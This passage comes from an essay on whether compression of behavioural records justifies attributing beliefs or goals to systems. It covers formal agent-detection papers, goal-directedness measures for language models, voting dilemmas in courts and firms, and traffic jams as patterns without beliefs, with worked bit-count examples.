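Orseau and colleagues suggest using the speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that take a long time to run. The interpreter is slow, so a device description that used it would get less weight. But this creates the opposite bias, because the device description is penalised for its computing time while the agent description gets the best actions worked out without any penalty. Almost anything may then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose counting the length of each goal twice.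 The factor of two seems arbitrary, and penalising both descriptions for running time would be more even-handed.

For groups, the interpreter matters most when an investigator looks for the best description that doesn't mention beliefs. A program that calculates which grants would best serve lasting projects, and then awards them, is a belief description in another notation. If the investigator counts it as belief-free, describing the group as a believer will hardly ever compress its behaviour much better. The investigator should therefore limit the belief-free descriptions to rules and equations that don't choose actions by calculating how well those actions would serve a goal.

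### Many interpretations of one system

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) ask whether one can consistently interpret a system's internal states as beliefs, rather than comparing predictions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the state of the world and must infer it from signals. An interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change by Bayes' rule whenever a signal arrives and every action is the best one given those beliefs.

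Their example is a machine that stores a single number, m, between 0 and 1. It performs action 1 if m is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. We can interpret m as the probability the machine assigns to a hidden state having the value 1. If m is 0.5 and signal 1 arrives, m rises to 0.648. If signal 2 arrives instead, m falls to 0.12, and a second signal 2 lowers it to 0.105, so the machine switches to action 1. These are the probabilities Bayes' rule gives for a decision problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978, and 0.1188 is the probability at which the best action changes.

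The hidden state doesn't have to exist, since Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to be consistent but not true. On their definition, even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as believing that it influences the world. The test also requires a complete account of how the internal states change. An investigator could obtain this for a small group of programs, but hardly for a board of directors.

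*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) uses only a system's outward behaviour. It attributes to the system a supposed environment and a condition for success, and counts this interpretation as permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once. The paper proves that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if success doesn't depend on what the system does, every behaviour is equally good. The paper also proves that a system is deterministic if and only if there is some goal and environment for which its behaviour is the only best one. We can construct such a goal and environment for any deterministic system by saying it believes that it will have no chance of success if it does anything other than what it actually does.

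They regard this as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues, since it means that no class of behaviour belongs only to agents. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they question whether anyone can tell agents from non-agents by behaviour even in principle. The interpreter turns an agent description into a device description by adding a fixed number of bits, and for deterministic systems their construction does the reverse, also for a fixed number of bits. So if both sides may use any program, neither description of such a system can be shorter than the other by more than a constant, and the saving per decision shrinks towards zero as the record grows.

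But McGregor and colleagues admit that their framework can't rank permissible interpretations, and suspect that the strange belief in their proof would rarely help to explain anything. One reason is that stating the belief that one must do exactly this requires specifying "this", which takes as many bits as describing the behaviour directly. So although the theorem shows that a belief description is always possible, the compression test is still needed to check whether it saves any length. That test works only if the investigator has limited the goals and rules that each description may use.

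### Few choices and lucky fits

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make two objections to defining agents by compression. One is that some systems have too few possible behaviours. For example, a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and then goes left or right could follow only four deterministic rules, so stating its rule takes 2 bits however many times it chooses. Saying that the mouse wants the cheese can't save more than 2 bits, even if it does want the cheese.

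This does limit what compression can detect, but the limit depends on how many rules are possible, and even a committee that only votes yes or no may have many possible rules. If each application contains ten yes/no facts, there are 1,024 possible applications, and stating an arbitrary rule for deciding them takes 1,024 bits. A goal that implied the right answer for most of them could save several hundred bits.

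The other objection is that compression measures only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves ideally for stopping the flow, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. They look for agents by intervening, which gives a different kind of evidence from a record of past behaviour.

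Saying that the rock "wants to block the pipe" compresses nothing, since "it stays where it is" is at least as short. A more elaborate coincidence could mislead us, as with Joe, who hated forty cities that all happened to have ward systems. Investigators can reduce this risk by using a record in which conditions varied. If the charity changed its application form halfway through and still chose lasting projects, the fit is much less likely to be a coincidence.

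### Bits per decision

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In their example, a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. For each level of success a cheese-seeker could have, they take the most random behaviour with that level of success, which avoids assuming anything about the mouse except its goal and its competence. They then choose the version that best predicts the mouse and subtract the score of a uniform guess from its score. The result is 0.19 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69 for a mouse that always gets the cheese.

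In bits, the score is 1 − H(0.2), or 0.28 out of 1. This is how many bits per decision the goal saves over the bit map, not counting the bits needed to state the goal. The rule "go to the side where the cheese is" would save just as many, so a high score doesn't show that a goal describes the mouse better than a habit does.

The score is useful for comparing goals. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares where wind blows the agent towards a cliff on 30% of its moves. When they enlarged the target area from one square to as many as four, the score for reaching the target fell, although the agent still behaved perfectly. More behaviours would reach a larger target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. They then used a neural network to search for the goal that best fitted the behaviour. The score stayed high because the agent always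 headed for the nearest squares of the target, and the search in effect found this narrower goal.

This partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard (2025). *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* asks how we could tell whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger, and concludes that such scores measure how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. If the mouse has met only one piece of cheese, the three goals predict the same behaviour, so the shortest description compresses it best. If it has met several kinds of food, a narrower goal improves compression only when it prevents enough errors to make up for the extra bits needed to describe it. The result does depend on the model, which is why compression gain always refers to a named rival and a stated record. Once an investigator has fixed these, the number of bits a given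 description saves is a matter of fact.

MacDermott and colleagues note that a search for the best goal gives any deterministic system the highest possible score if goals may refer to the system's own actions, since one such goal is to do exactly what it does. They therefore consider only goals about other variables, such as positions in the grid, and mention that one could instead penalise complicated goals, as counting model bits does. Their method also requires the investigator to run alternative behaviours in the same environment, so a record alone is not enough. Another limit is that two almost identical systems can get very different scores if one early difference leads them into different situations.

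Rajcic and Søgaard raise another problem that matters more for groups. If two mice choose at the same moment and each cares what the other does, we can't model either without modelling what it expects of the other. Known methods for doing this need time that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The problem arises when we describe a committee's members individually, but not when we describe the whole committee as one agent. An investigator may therefore have to settle for a crude description of the members. If the one-agent description compressed behaviour better than that, collective belief would look better supported than it is.

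Failure can also have causes other than a lack of purpose. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its ability − random result).

In an experiment in March and April 2025, eight language models had to build towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly. The models took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, so some of their mistakes came from not using an ability they had. A belief description of a committee should likewise include the limits of its competence. If a committee can't read balance sheets, saying so may be shorter than listing each resulting mistake as an exception.

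Mistakes may also have a pattern. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model navigate grids, some of which had a door on the route and a key that opened it. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. An investigator who treated these moves as random would use more bits than necessary to encode them.

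### Countries as single agents

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, extend this line of work to groups. They count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts them. In their simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries vote on how much each country should pollute. Every citizen gains from their own country's pollution and loses from the world total. The researchers change the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculate the new results.

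They then replace the citizens of each country with one imaginary agent that has preferences of the same form. They train a neural network to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the agent's. To judge the results, they compare the predictions with a baseline in which pollution stays at its level from before the change.

| Voting system | Error when countries are agents | Error of the baseline | Reduction in error |
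|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, in which payments give voters a reason to be honest | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator, in which one citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The method clearly distinguishes voting systems that combine the citizens' preferences from one that doesn't. But the baseline is very weak, because it predicts that nothing will change. A simple equation relating pollution to the citizens' average preference might do nearly as well as the imaginary agents. Jørgensen and colleagues don't report that comparison, or count the bits needed to specify the neural network, which takes a separate input for every citizen. Their results show that treating these countries as agents can predict their behaviour, but not yet that it is the shortest way to do so.

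### A procedure for groups

An investigator can combine these methods into a test of collective belief.

1. **Set the boundary.** Decide who belongs to the group, and whether it includes staff, software and the people who wrote its rules. This can change the answer. Kenton and colleagues deny that a thermostat is an agent, but accept that a thermostat together with the process of designing it is one.
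2. **Choose the variables and the period.** Say which actions the descriptions must reproduce, in how much detail, and which inputs all of them may use for free. It is better to record decisions than results. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) gives the example of the best poker player at the table, who may still lose through bad luck.
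3. **Fit the rivals.** Fit a belief description of the group, the best group-level description without beliefs and the best member-level description to the earlier part of the record. Put as much effort into the rivals as into the belief description.
4. **Count the bits.** Add the model bits to the bits for exceptions, and include the bit map for comparison.
5. **Score the forecasts.** Use each fitted description, without changes, to predict the later part of the record.
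6. **Vary the choices.** Repeat the test with other reasonable boundaries, variables, periods and languages.

Suppose an investigator fits the three descriptions of the grants committee to its first 600 decisions and then uses them to predict the next 400. The error rates in the first period are the same as before, so the belief description assigns each of its predictions a probability of 95%, the habit rule 88% and the member-level description 97%. In the second period, two members leave and are replaced.

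| Description | Model bits | Errors in first 600 | Bits for first 600 | Errors in next 400 | Bits for next 400 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group beliefs | 200 | 30 | 172 | 30 | 157 | 529 |
| Habit rule | 60 | 72 | 318 | 52 | 223 | 601 |
| Members | 510 | 18 | 117 | 40 | 218 | 845 |

On the first 600 decisions alone, the belief description takes 372 bits and the habit rule 378, a difference too small to decide between them. The later decisions widen the gap by 66 bits. The member-level description was the most accurate at first, but it contained no information about the new members. Its errors also added more bits because it assigned higher probabilities to its predictions. An error adds 5.1 bits when the wrong prediction was given a probability of 97%, but only 3.1 bits when it was given 88%.

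The forecasts don't replace the count of model bits. They test whether a pattern is projectible, and they expose a description that fits old decisions only by accident, but they ignore the description's length. A member-level description of a million bits would do better on the forecasts if it were slightly more accurate, even though its total code length would be much greater than the belief description's. Someone who only wants to know what the committee will do next might reasonably choose it, but the claim that belief talk compresses the committee's behaviour depends on total code length.

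The belief description's lead may also depend on a few cases. If the member-level description had made 27 errors in the second period instead of 40, it would have forecast as accurately as the belief description. So the investigator should check whether the 13 extra errors all came in the month after the two members left, and whether a member-level description that included the new members would do better.

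For the last step, the investigator could move the dividing date, count the staff who screen applications as part of the committee, or treat deferred applications as a third kind of decision. Arghal and colleagues made a similar check by rotating and reflecting their grids, which left the model's performance essentially unchanged. For a committee, the equivalent might be to shuffle the agenda. If the belief description keeps its lead throughout, the result doesn't depend on how the investigator set up the test. If it leads only when the record includes applicants who have had a grant before, the investigator should claim only that the committee has beliefs about those applicants. Synergy measures, which researchers have used in experiments on groups of language models, can add evidence about what the members do jointly, but they don't test whether "believes" and "wants" shorten the description.

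## Committees and firms: when a group description beats a description of its members

Courts, boards and firms are the strongest candidates for having collective beliefs, because they have procedures for reaching a view and people who act on it. The main alternative to describing such a group as a believer is to describe its members. List and Pettit's argument for treating such groups as agents starts from a puzzle about voting.

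### Three judges and a contract

Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes damages. By law, the builder owes damages only if there was a valid contract (p) and the builder broke it (q). The judges vote as follows.

| | Valid contract (p) | Builder broke it (q) | Owes damages (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
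| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* gives a version with "or", in which either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession would justify a retrial. Two of the three judges favour a retrial, but for different reasons, and a majority rejects each reason.

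Under a premise-based procedure, the court votes on p and q separately and then accepts whatever follows. It therefore holds that the builder owes damages, although two of its three judges disagree. Under a conclusion-based procedure, it votes only on damages and rejects the claim, but does not settle which premise it rejects. Moen thinks the premise-based procedure is a firmer basis for group agency, because we expect an agent to have reasons for its conclusions.

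A group can even hold a view that all its members reject. Moen takes an example of this from Dietrich and List, which we adapt here to a car maker. The engineers decide whether a car has a fault, and the lawyers decide whether such a fault would require a recall. The engineers think the car has a fault that doesn't require a recall. The lawyers think such a fault would require a recall, but that the car doesn't have it. The firm accepts each department's view on the question that department decides, and concludes that it must recall the car, which nobody in either department believes.

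List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. No procedure can meet all four conditions in their proof, which Alexander and Morley (2021) set out in *Accounting for groups*. A procedure must work for any consistent views the members hold, give the group consistent and complete views, and give every member equal weight. The fourth condition, systematicity, requires it to settle each proposition using only the members' views on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. The proof for three judges is short. Equal weight and systematicity together imply that the court's view on a proposition depends only on how many judges accept it.

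1. If one judge accepts a proposition, two accept its negation. The court must accept exactly one of these, so one vote and two votes must have opposite results.
2. In the table, p and q have two votes each and "p and q" has one. If two votes were enough for acceptance, one would have to be enough too, which step 1 rules out. So the court accepts propositions with one vote and rejects those with two.
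3. Suppose one judge accepts only p, another accepts only q, and the third accepts neither. The court accepts p and q, so it must accept "p and q", which has no votes. It must therefore reject any proposition with three votes.
4. Suppose all three judges accept p, and one of them also accepts q. The court rejects p, which has three votes, but accepts "p and q", which has one. This is inconsistent.

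List and Pettit respond by giving up systematicity. Under the premise-based procedure, the votes on damages alone don't determine the court's view. If judge A accepted both premises and the others accepted neither, one judge would still favour damages, but the court would reject them. They therefore infer that a group's attitude is not a simple function of its members' attitudes to the same proposition, and conclude that such a group is an agent in its own right.

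Alexander and Morley reply that we can still explain the court's view from the judges' views on p and q, together with the rule. They consider two readings of List and Pettit's claim that we have "little chance of tracking" a group agent by looking at individuals. If it means only that this would be impractical, they find it uninteresting. If it means that no description of individuals could express the connection, they see little evidence that any actual group is like this. They found violations of all four conditions at an international regulatory board, and could explain them by looking at individuals. Neither reading covers the weaker claim that describing the members takes more bits.

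### What the votes cost

Suppose the court decides 1,000 cases and the record includes every vote. Each judge can take one of four positions on p and q, so if these are equally likely, the votes take six bits per case, or 6,000 in total. Listing the court's own rulings on p and q would take another 2,000 bits. But the premise-based rule takes perhaps 20 bits to state and reproduces all of those rulings from the votes, so the court's beliefs are redundant for anyone who already has the votes.

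Now suppose that the judges' votes are partly predictable from the case files, which any description may use without adding to its length. Describing how the court understands contracts and breaches takes 150 bits and gets 5% of the 2,000 rulings wrong. A member-level description takes 100 bits for each judge and 20 for the rule. It predicts each vote with 90% accuracy, and its errors are independent. It predicts that the judges will agree on nine questions out of ten, and it gets only 2.8% of those rulings wrong, because an error requires at least two judges to vote differently than predicted. Where it predicts a split, it gets 17.2% of the rulings wrong.

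| What the record contains | Members' views and the rule | Court's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings only, same three judges | 784 bits | 723 bits |
| Rulings only, two new judges midway | 984 bits | 723 bits |
| Rulings and every vote | 3,134 bits | 3,620 bits |

The belief description is shorter than the member-level description if the record omits the votes, and the difference grows when new judges arrive. If the record includes the votes, the belief description also has to list who dissented, and the member-level description is shorter. The judges behave the same way in the first and last rows, which differ only in what the descriptions have to reproduce.

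We leave out the votes because they are the judges' behaviour rather than the court's. Similarly, we don't require a description of a person's beliefs to reproduce every signal in their brain. If we did, their movements would follow from the signals, and their beliefs would look as redundant as the court's. But many courts publish their votes and dissents, and lawyers use them to predict later cases. The same is true of legislatures, and Moen (2024) argues that political theorists should continue to model these as collections of individuals. An investigator should therefore report the results with and without the votes, and say which record supports attributing beliefs to the group.

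This would also reduce a problem Pettigrew raises in *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2022). He argues that statements about group belief have so many possible meanings that listeners often can't tell which is intended, and that we should stop making them. "Attributing this belief to the court shortens the record of its rulings" is much less ambiguous.

The court's procedure also matters, because a consistent court takes fewer bits to describe. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each judge's views on p and q are like coin tosses, and the court decides p, q and damages by separate majority votes. Six of the 64 possible combinations of votes then produce the dilemma. In 1,000 cases, the court accepts both premises about 250 times, and in about 94 of these it denies damages anyway. An observer who assumes that the court's verdict follows from its findings on p and q needs about 239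 bits to list these exceptions, whereas a court that uses the premise-based rule produces none.

Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, draws a different lesson from the dilemma. People can tell us what they intend, but he thinks we can identify a group's intention only through whatever determines it, such as a majority vote. So he keeps the rule and concludes that groups are not wholly rational. His conclusion fits the court with separate majority votes. But his claim about identification seems too strong, because observers often attribute beliefs to a firm based on its prices and investments without knowing how it made its decisions.

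### Firms: shares, software and roles

A description of a firm's members may have to include much more than their opinions. Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello (2020), in *Hybrid collective intentionality*, argue that a group's attitudes can depend on things other than its members' attitudes. Two of their examples come from the philosopher Brian Epstein: shareholders' votes count in proportion to their shares, and the board of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority can set fares only after a parliamentarian, who is not a member, has opened the session. In another example, a company's outside lawyers take a legal position for it that nobody inside the company understands.

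All this can make a member-level description very long. If a firm has 1,000 shareholders and the size of each holding takes ten bits to record, the holdings alone take 10,000 bits. A short description of what the firm believes might predict its decisions nearly as well. But if one shareholder owns 60% of the shares, we need only that person's views to predict the decisions, and there is little reason to attribute beliefs to the firm as a whole.

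Brouwer and colleagues also imagine that Starbucks gradually replaces its staff with software and machines while behaving as before. At first the company believes it should expand into Namibia because a manager believes this, and later because planning software recommends it. Brouwer and colleagues see no reason to stop attributing the belief to Starbucks. The description of the company's belief stays the same throughout, while a description of its parts has to be updated with each replacement.

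However, some descriptions of a group's members also stay accurate when staff change. In a doctoral thesis, Gab argues that role-based accounts best explain how institutions act, although he finds problems with them. On these accounts, an institution acts when its members carry out their roles. If a firm's finance director rejects any project that would lose money in its first year, whoever holds the post, we can predict the rejections without knowing the director's name. So a belief description isn't necessarily better than a description of roles just because it outlasts particular employees. For a small firm with fixed rules, the description of roles may well be shorter.

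### Members who vote strategically

Moen's main objection to group agency is that members may misreport their views. He imagines a party with three members who all believe that greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them deny that this would commit the party to supporting cuts in emissions, and above all they want to prevent the party from supporting cuts. Under the premise-based procedure, they guard against that outcome by voting against the claim about warming. The party then denies something that all its members believe and that the evidence clearly supports. An observer who assumed that the party was rational and well informed would have predicted the opposite.

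List and Pettit recognise this problem, and show that members have no incentive to misreport if the group decides each proposition independently and extra votes for a proposition can never cause the group to reject it. When propositions are logically connected, only defective procedures such as dictatorship reliably remove the incentive. So they also suggest changing what members care about, for example by creating a culture in which people admire sincerity. Moen answers that this makes group agency depend on an idealisation, although the concept of group agency was supposed to help us predict real groups.

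Strategic voting makes some groups harder to predict, but it can also follow a pattern. Suppose the party votes on 200 factual claims and goes against the evidence on 30 of them. If these exceptions seem random, they take 122 bits to list. But suppose the party denies every claim that would commit it to cutting emissions, and this accounts for 28 of the exceptions. Stating that rule takes perhaps 25 bits and listing the other two exceptions takes 16, which saves 81 bits. Moen says we can find no group-level pattern in his example, but we might find one over many votes. If the members' alliances change from vote to vote, there may be no such pattern, and we would have to describe the members.

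Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, also argues that the members' preferences, not the procedure, determine what the group concludes. In the builder's case, if judges B and C care most about preventing an award of damages, B can vote against p and C against q under the premise-based procedure, and the court rejects the claim. If instead B cares most about having the court accept p, and C about having it accept q, both can vote for damages under the conclusion-based procedure, which commits the court to both premises. Either procedure can therefore produce either result. Whoever sets the agenda also has power, because the honest votes in the table lead to damages if the court votes on the premises, but not if it votes only on the conclusion.

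Moen relies on Dennett's principle of parsimony, that we should attribute no more intelligence or rationality to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. Since the members' beliefs and desires explain the result, he sees no need for a group mind. But a description that attributes fewer minds can be longer. To predict strategic votes, an observer must know what each judge believes, which proposition each cares about and what each expects the others to do. If the judges' priorities take 20 bits each, the member-level description of the rulings grows from 784 bits to 844, unless the additions prevent enough errors to offset the added length.

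His argument works better if all the judges care only about the outcome. The court's verdict on damages is then the majority's view, so we can say what most of the judges think without attributing a belief to the court. Cases support List and Pettit when members care about the reasons and vote sincerely on them, and an investigator would have to check how common such cases are in a given group.

### Two committees with the same members

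Strohmaier (2019), in *Two theories of group agency*, argues that interpretivists cannot always tell which of two groups has an attitude. He imagines a philosophy department that fills its committees by drawing names from an urn. By chance, its teaching committee and its public engagement committee have the same five members, who hide alarm clocks around the department as a prank. Only the teaching committee planned the prank, but nothing in the members' outward behaviour shows this.

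An interpretivist can reply that the teaching committee would admit to the prank if questioned. Strohmaier therefore adds a case in which each committee can dissolve itself or the other just by intending to. At a joint meeting, the members agree to toss a coin. Each committee will intend to dissolve itself if the coin lands heads and the other if it lands tails. Both committees cease to exist once the coin lands, so neither can explain its intention. Questioning them before the toss wouldn't have helped either.

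The members still know what each committee intended. Functionalists can use this knowledge because they identify an attitude by the causal role of a state inside the system. Strohmaier thinks interpretivists can't use it because they consider only a group's outward behaviour, which he defines as its members' dealings with things outside the group.

Strohmaier rejects four replies that interpretivists could give. They could treat the two committees as one, but the committees have different duties. They could say that there is no fact about which committee intended what, but the members are in no doubt. They could deny that the committees have intentions, but that is implausible for such ordinary committees if any groups have intentions. Finally, they could count the meeting as outward behaviour, but Strohmaier thinks their view would then hardly differ from functionalism. Pagano's *Functionalism,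 Pluralities, and Groups* (2023) disputes a related inference, arguing that such cases don't show that a group is anything more than its members.

If the record contains only outward behaviour, the two attributions are equally long and fit equally well, as with the two interpretations of Ella. But we can also measure the code length of a record of what the five members say afterwards. Listing their answers separately would take five bits, while stating what their committee intended and assuming that everyone remembers it would take only one. However, "the coin landed heads and all five saw it" also takes one bit. The evidence that distinguishes the committees comes from inside the meeting, and a description of the members accounts for it just as well. A defender of collective belief who admits such evidence to answer Strohmaier therefore risks making the committees' attitudes redundant.

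### Whose beliefs are they?

A philosopher can accept interpretivism about people and still reject the argument for collective belief. One such critic compares a firm to a car on the road. We can predict that the car ahead will stop at a red light, but the beliefs belong to the driver. When we predict what Ford will do, we may likewise be predicting what its executives will do. The comparison seems right for a firm in which one person decides everything. It is less convincing for the car maker that recalls a car when none of its engineers or lawyers thinks a recall is necessary, because nobody there has the belief we attribute to the firm.

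The critic also argues that once we have interpreted the executives, interpreting the firm gives us no further predictive power. This may be true for someone who already has a description of the executives, just as the court's beliefs were redundant for someone who already had the votes. But to compare the two descriptions fairly, we have to count all the bits that each one needs, including those used to describe the executives.

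Another objection is that groups might accept claims without believing them, as a lawyer accepts a client's innocence for the purposes of a trial. "Ford accepts that high fuel prices reduce sales of large vehicles" predicts its discounts as well as "Ford believes" does, and is just as short. The critic concludes that interpretivism doesn't establish group belief and that we have good reason to be sceptical about it. Code length can't distinguish belief from acceptance on a record of prices alone, but it might on a wider record, because someone who accepts a claim only for one purpose should act differently when the purpose changes. If Ford also relied on the claim in its investments, lobbying and private forecasts, "believes" would cover behaviour that "accepts for the purpose of setting prices" leaves out.

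*Belief beyond groups* (2023) argues that groups can't have beliefs, because beliefs must be integrated in consciousness into a framework of rational relations. This objection couldn't be answered with any such record. Interpretivists deny that belief requires consciousness, so the dispute is about their definition of belief rather than how well it applies to groups.

Pettit accepts that some talk of group attitudes is fictional, such as talk of what the bond market thinks. But according to Moen, Pettit holds that an organised group's agency is not fictional if we can reliably interpret the group as an agent. List and Pettit require a group agent to be consistent, respond to facts and be able to act. These conditions are demanding, and Strohmaier uses humanity as an example of a group that doesn't meet them. We could roughly predict human behaviour by saying that humanity intends to warm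 the planet, but then we couldn't explain why it closes coal plants.

Describing a group as a believer can save bits on a narrow record even if the group doesn't meet these conditions. A wider record helps, because a description of the group as rational needs exceptions whenever the group contradicts itself or ignores evidence. But List and Pettit also want a group to be able to restore consistency when its members' votes conflict. Two courts whose judges have never faced the dilemma could have identical records, even if only one court has a rule for resolving it. The code lengths would then be the same for both, and an investigator would have to read the courts' rules or wait for a case that raises the dilemma.

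## Traffic waves and crowds: real patterns without beliefs?

A traffic jam or a crowd has no procedure for reaching a view, unlike a court, which has rules for turning its judges' votes into a ruling. Each driver or pedestrian mostly responds to the people nearby. Traffic waves are the easiest case to study, because researchers can produce them on a test track and record what every car does.

### How a jam forms without a bottleneck

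Drivers often crawl through a jam and find no accident, roadworks or lane closure at the end of it. In 2008, a group led by the physicist Yuki Sugiyama showed with real cars that such jams can form simply because the road is too full. Nagoya University's press release *交通事故か? 道路工事か? ボトルネックか? 違う、ただ車が多すぎるだけだ* (2008), whose title ends "no, there are just too many cars", describes the experiment. Twenty-two people drove round a 230-metre circular track, with instructions to keep to 30 km/h. The cars flowed freely at first, but nobody holds a perfectly steady speed, and small changes passed back from car to car and grew until some cars had to stop briefly.

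The changes grow because drivers react late. When one driver slows slightly, the next takes a moment to respond. By then the gap has shrunk, so the second driver has to brake a little harder, and the third harder still. If the gaps are long, drivers can ignore a small change and it dies out. These jams do have triggers, but very small ones. *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems*, a review by the physicist Dirk Helbing, cites a finding that free traffic can break down after a single lane change in front of tightly packed cars.

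Sugiyama's jam moved backwards round the track at about the speed of jams on real expressways. In a larger experiment, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, measured jams moving backwards at about 20 km/h. They used a 314-metre circuit inside a baseball stadium and varied the number of cars from 10 to 40. Traffic flowed smoothly with 25 cars or fewer. Jams appeared with 28 or more, although at 28 and 30 cars traffic sometimes flowed freely. This puts the critical density at between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre. On an expressway it is closer to 25 cars per kilometre, but cars there go about three times as fast and need about three times the space.

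The threshold also depends on how people drive. On the first day of the experiment, speeds did not become more uneven as the researchers added cars, even with 40 on the circuit. Tadaki and colleagues attributed this to the drivers' extreme caution and left most of that day's data out of their analysis.

### A model of the drivers

Physicists can reproduce these jams with a single equation for each car. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, set out one of the standard versions, the optimal velocity model:

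dv/dt = α[V(s) − v].

Here v is the car's speed, s is the gap to the car in front, and V(s) is the speed drivers prefer at that gap. V rises with the gap and levels off at the speed limit. The constant α measures how quickly drivers adjust.

If every car has the same gap and travels at V(s), the equation predicts that nothing will change. To find out whether this smooth flow can last, we can shift each car slightly from its place. Let yₙ be the shift of car n, with car n + 1 in front of it, and write V′ for the rise in preferred speed with each extra metre of gap. For small shifts,

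yₙ″ = α[V′(yₙ₊₁ − yₙ) − yₙ′].

Trying a solution of the form yₙ = exp(ikn + zt) gives z² + αz = αV′(exp(ik) − 1). For a disturbance spread over many cars, k is small, and

z ≈ iV′k + V′(V′/α − ½)k².

The first term shows that the disturbance passes back through the line at V′ cars per second. The second determines whether it grows, which it does if V′ > α/2. Suppose α is 1 per second, so the threshold is ½. In dense traffic, an extra metre of gap might raise the preferred speed by 0.8 metres per second, so small disturbances grow. In lighter traffic, an extra metre might raise it by only 0.2, so they fade. Slower reactions mean a smaller α, which makes jams more likely.

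More detailed models match the experiments closely. In the simulations of *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025), the stadium circuit sustains a wave once it has 27 cars, between the 25 that flowed freely and the 28 that jammed in the experiments. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008) reports that waves on German motorways move against the traffic at about 15 km/h, and that a similar model reproduces this speed.

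A wave can also last far longer than any car stays in it. Kerner (1996) found jams that kept their structure for at least 50 minutes while they crossed a 13.1 km stretch of motorway. If one car per lane leaves the front of a jam every two seconds, 1,500 cars per lane leave in 50 minutes.

### The wave in bits

A log of an experiment like Sugiyama's could record whether each of the 22 cars is stopped or moving, once a second for 600 seconds. The bit map takes 22 × 600 = 13,200 bits. If the jam usually contains five cars and passes back by one car per second, each car stops for five seconds in every 22, one second later than the car in front. Stating this rule takes perhaps 50 bits. If the rule is wrong about a random 3% of the entries, the 396 exceptions take another 2,566 bits.

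| Description | Bits to state it | Bits for the rest of the log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit map | 0 | 13,200 | 13,200 |
| "Five cars in 22 are stopped, on average" | 10 | 10,207 | 10,217 |
| Wave | 50 | 2,566 | 2,616 |
| Wave that wants to go upstream | 65 | 2,566 | 2,631 |

The wave description is 10,584 bits shorter than the bit map and about 7,600 bits shorter than a description that gives only the proportion of stopped cars, so most of the saving comes from knowing where the jam is. The set of cars in the jam changes completely every five seconds, and each car passes through the jam about 27 times in ten minutes. The description can omit this turnover, just as an observer can follow one of Dennett's gliders without listing its cells.

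Adding that the jam wants to go upstream takes 15 more bits, on the assumption in the table, and removes no exceptions, because the wave description already includes the jam's direction and speed. Replacing the wave description with the desire wouldn't help either, because "it wants to go upstream" leaves out the jam's speed and the number of cars it holds, which we would have to state anyway. Attributing a goal shortens a description when something can pursue that goal in many ways, but the jam only ever moves in one way. The wave is therefore a real pattern, but we have no reason from the log to call it a believer.

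A description of the drivers wouldn't make the wave redundant under the definition that Suñé and Martínez repaired, under which a longer pattern can't make a shorter one dispensable. The wave takes 50 bits to state. Suppose that the optimal velocity model and its constants take 100 bits, and that the cars' starting positions and speeds take 350, for 450 in all. If the model then reproduced the log with only 2% exceptions, the total would be 2,317 bits, about 300 fewer than for the wave, but the wave would still be a real pattern because it is shorter to state. In practice the model would probably do worse, because simulated drivers soon diverge from real ones.

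Physicists sometimes describe traffic in terms of goals too. Helbing's review discusses the idea that congested traffic drives itself towards the critical density, saying it "tries to re-establish the largest vehicle density associated with free flow". *Deterministic Models for Traffic Jams* explains this behaviour by the rule that cars follow when they accelerate. In its model, cars move a whole number of spaces at each step. Cars leaving a dense jam all accelerate by the same rule, so they come out at the top speed of five spaces per step, with successive cars six spaces apart. That spacing gives the critical density. Anyone who knows the acceleration rule can predict it, so "tries" is at best a convenient way of talking.

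### Cars that damp the wave

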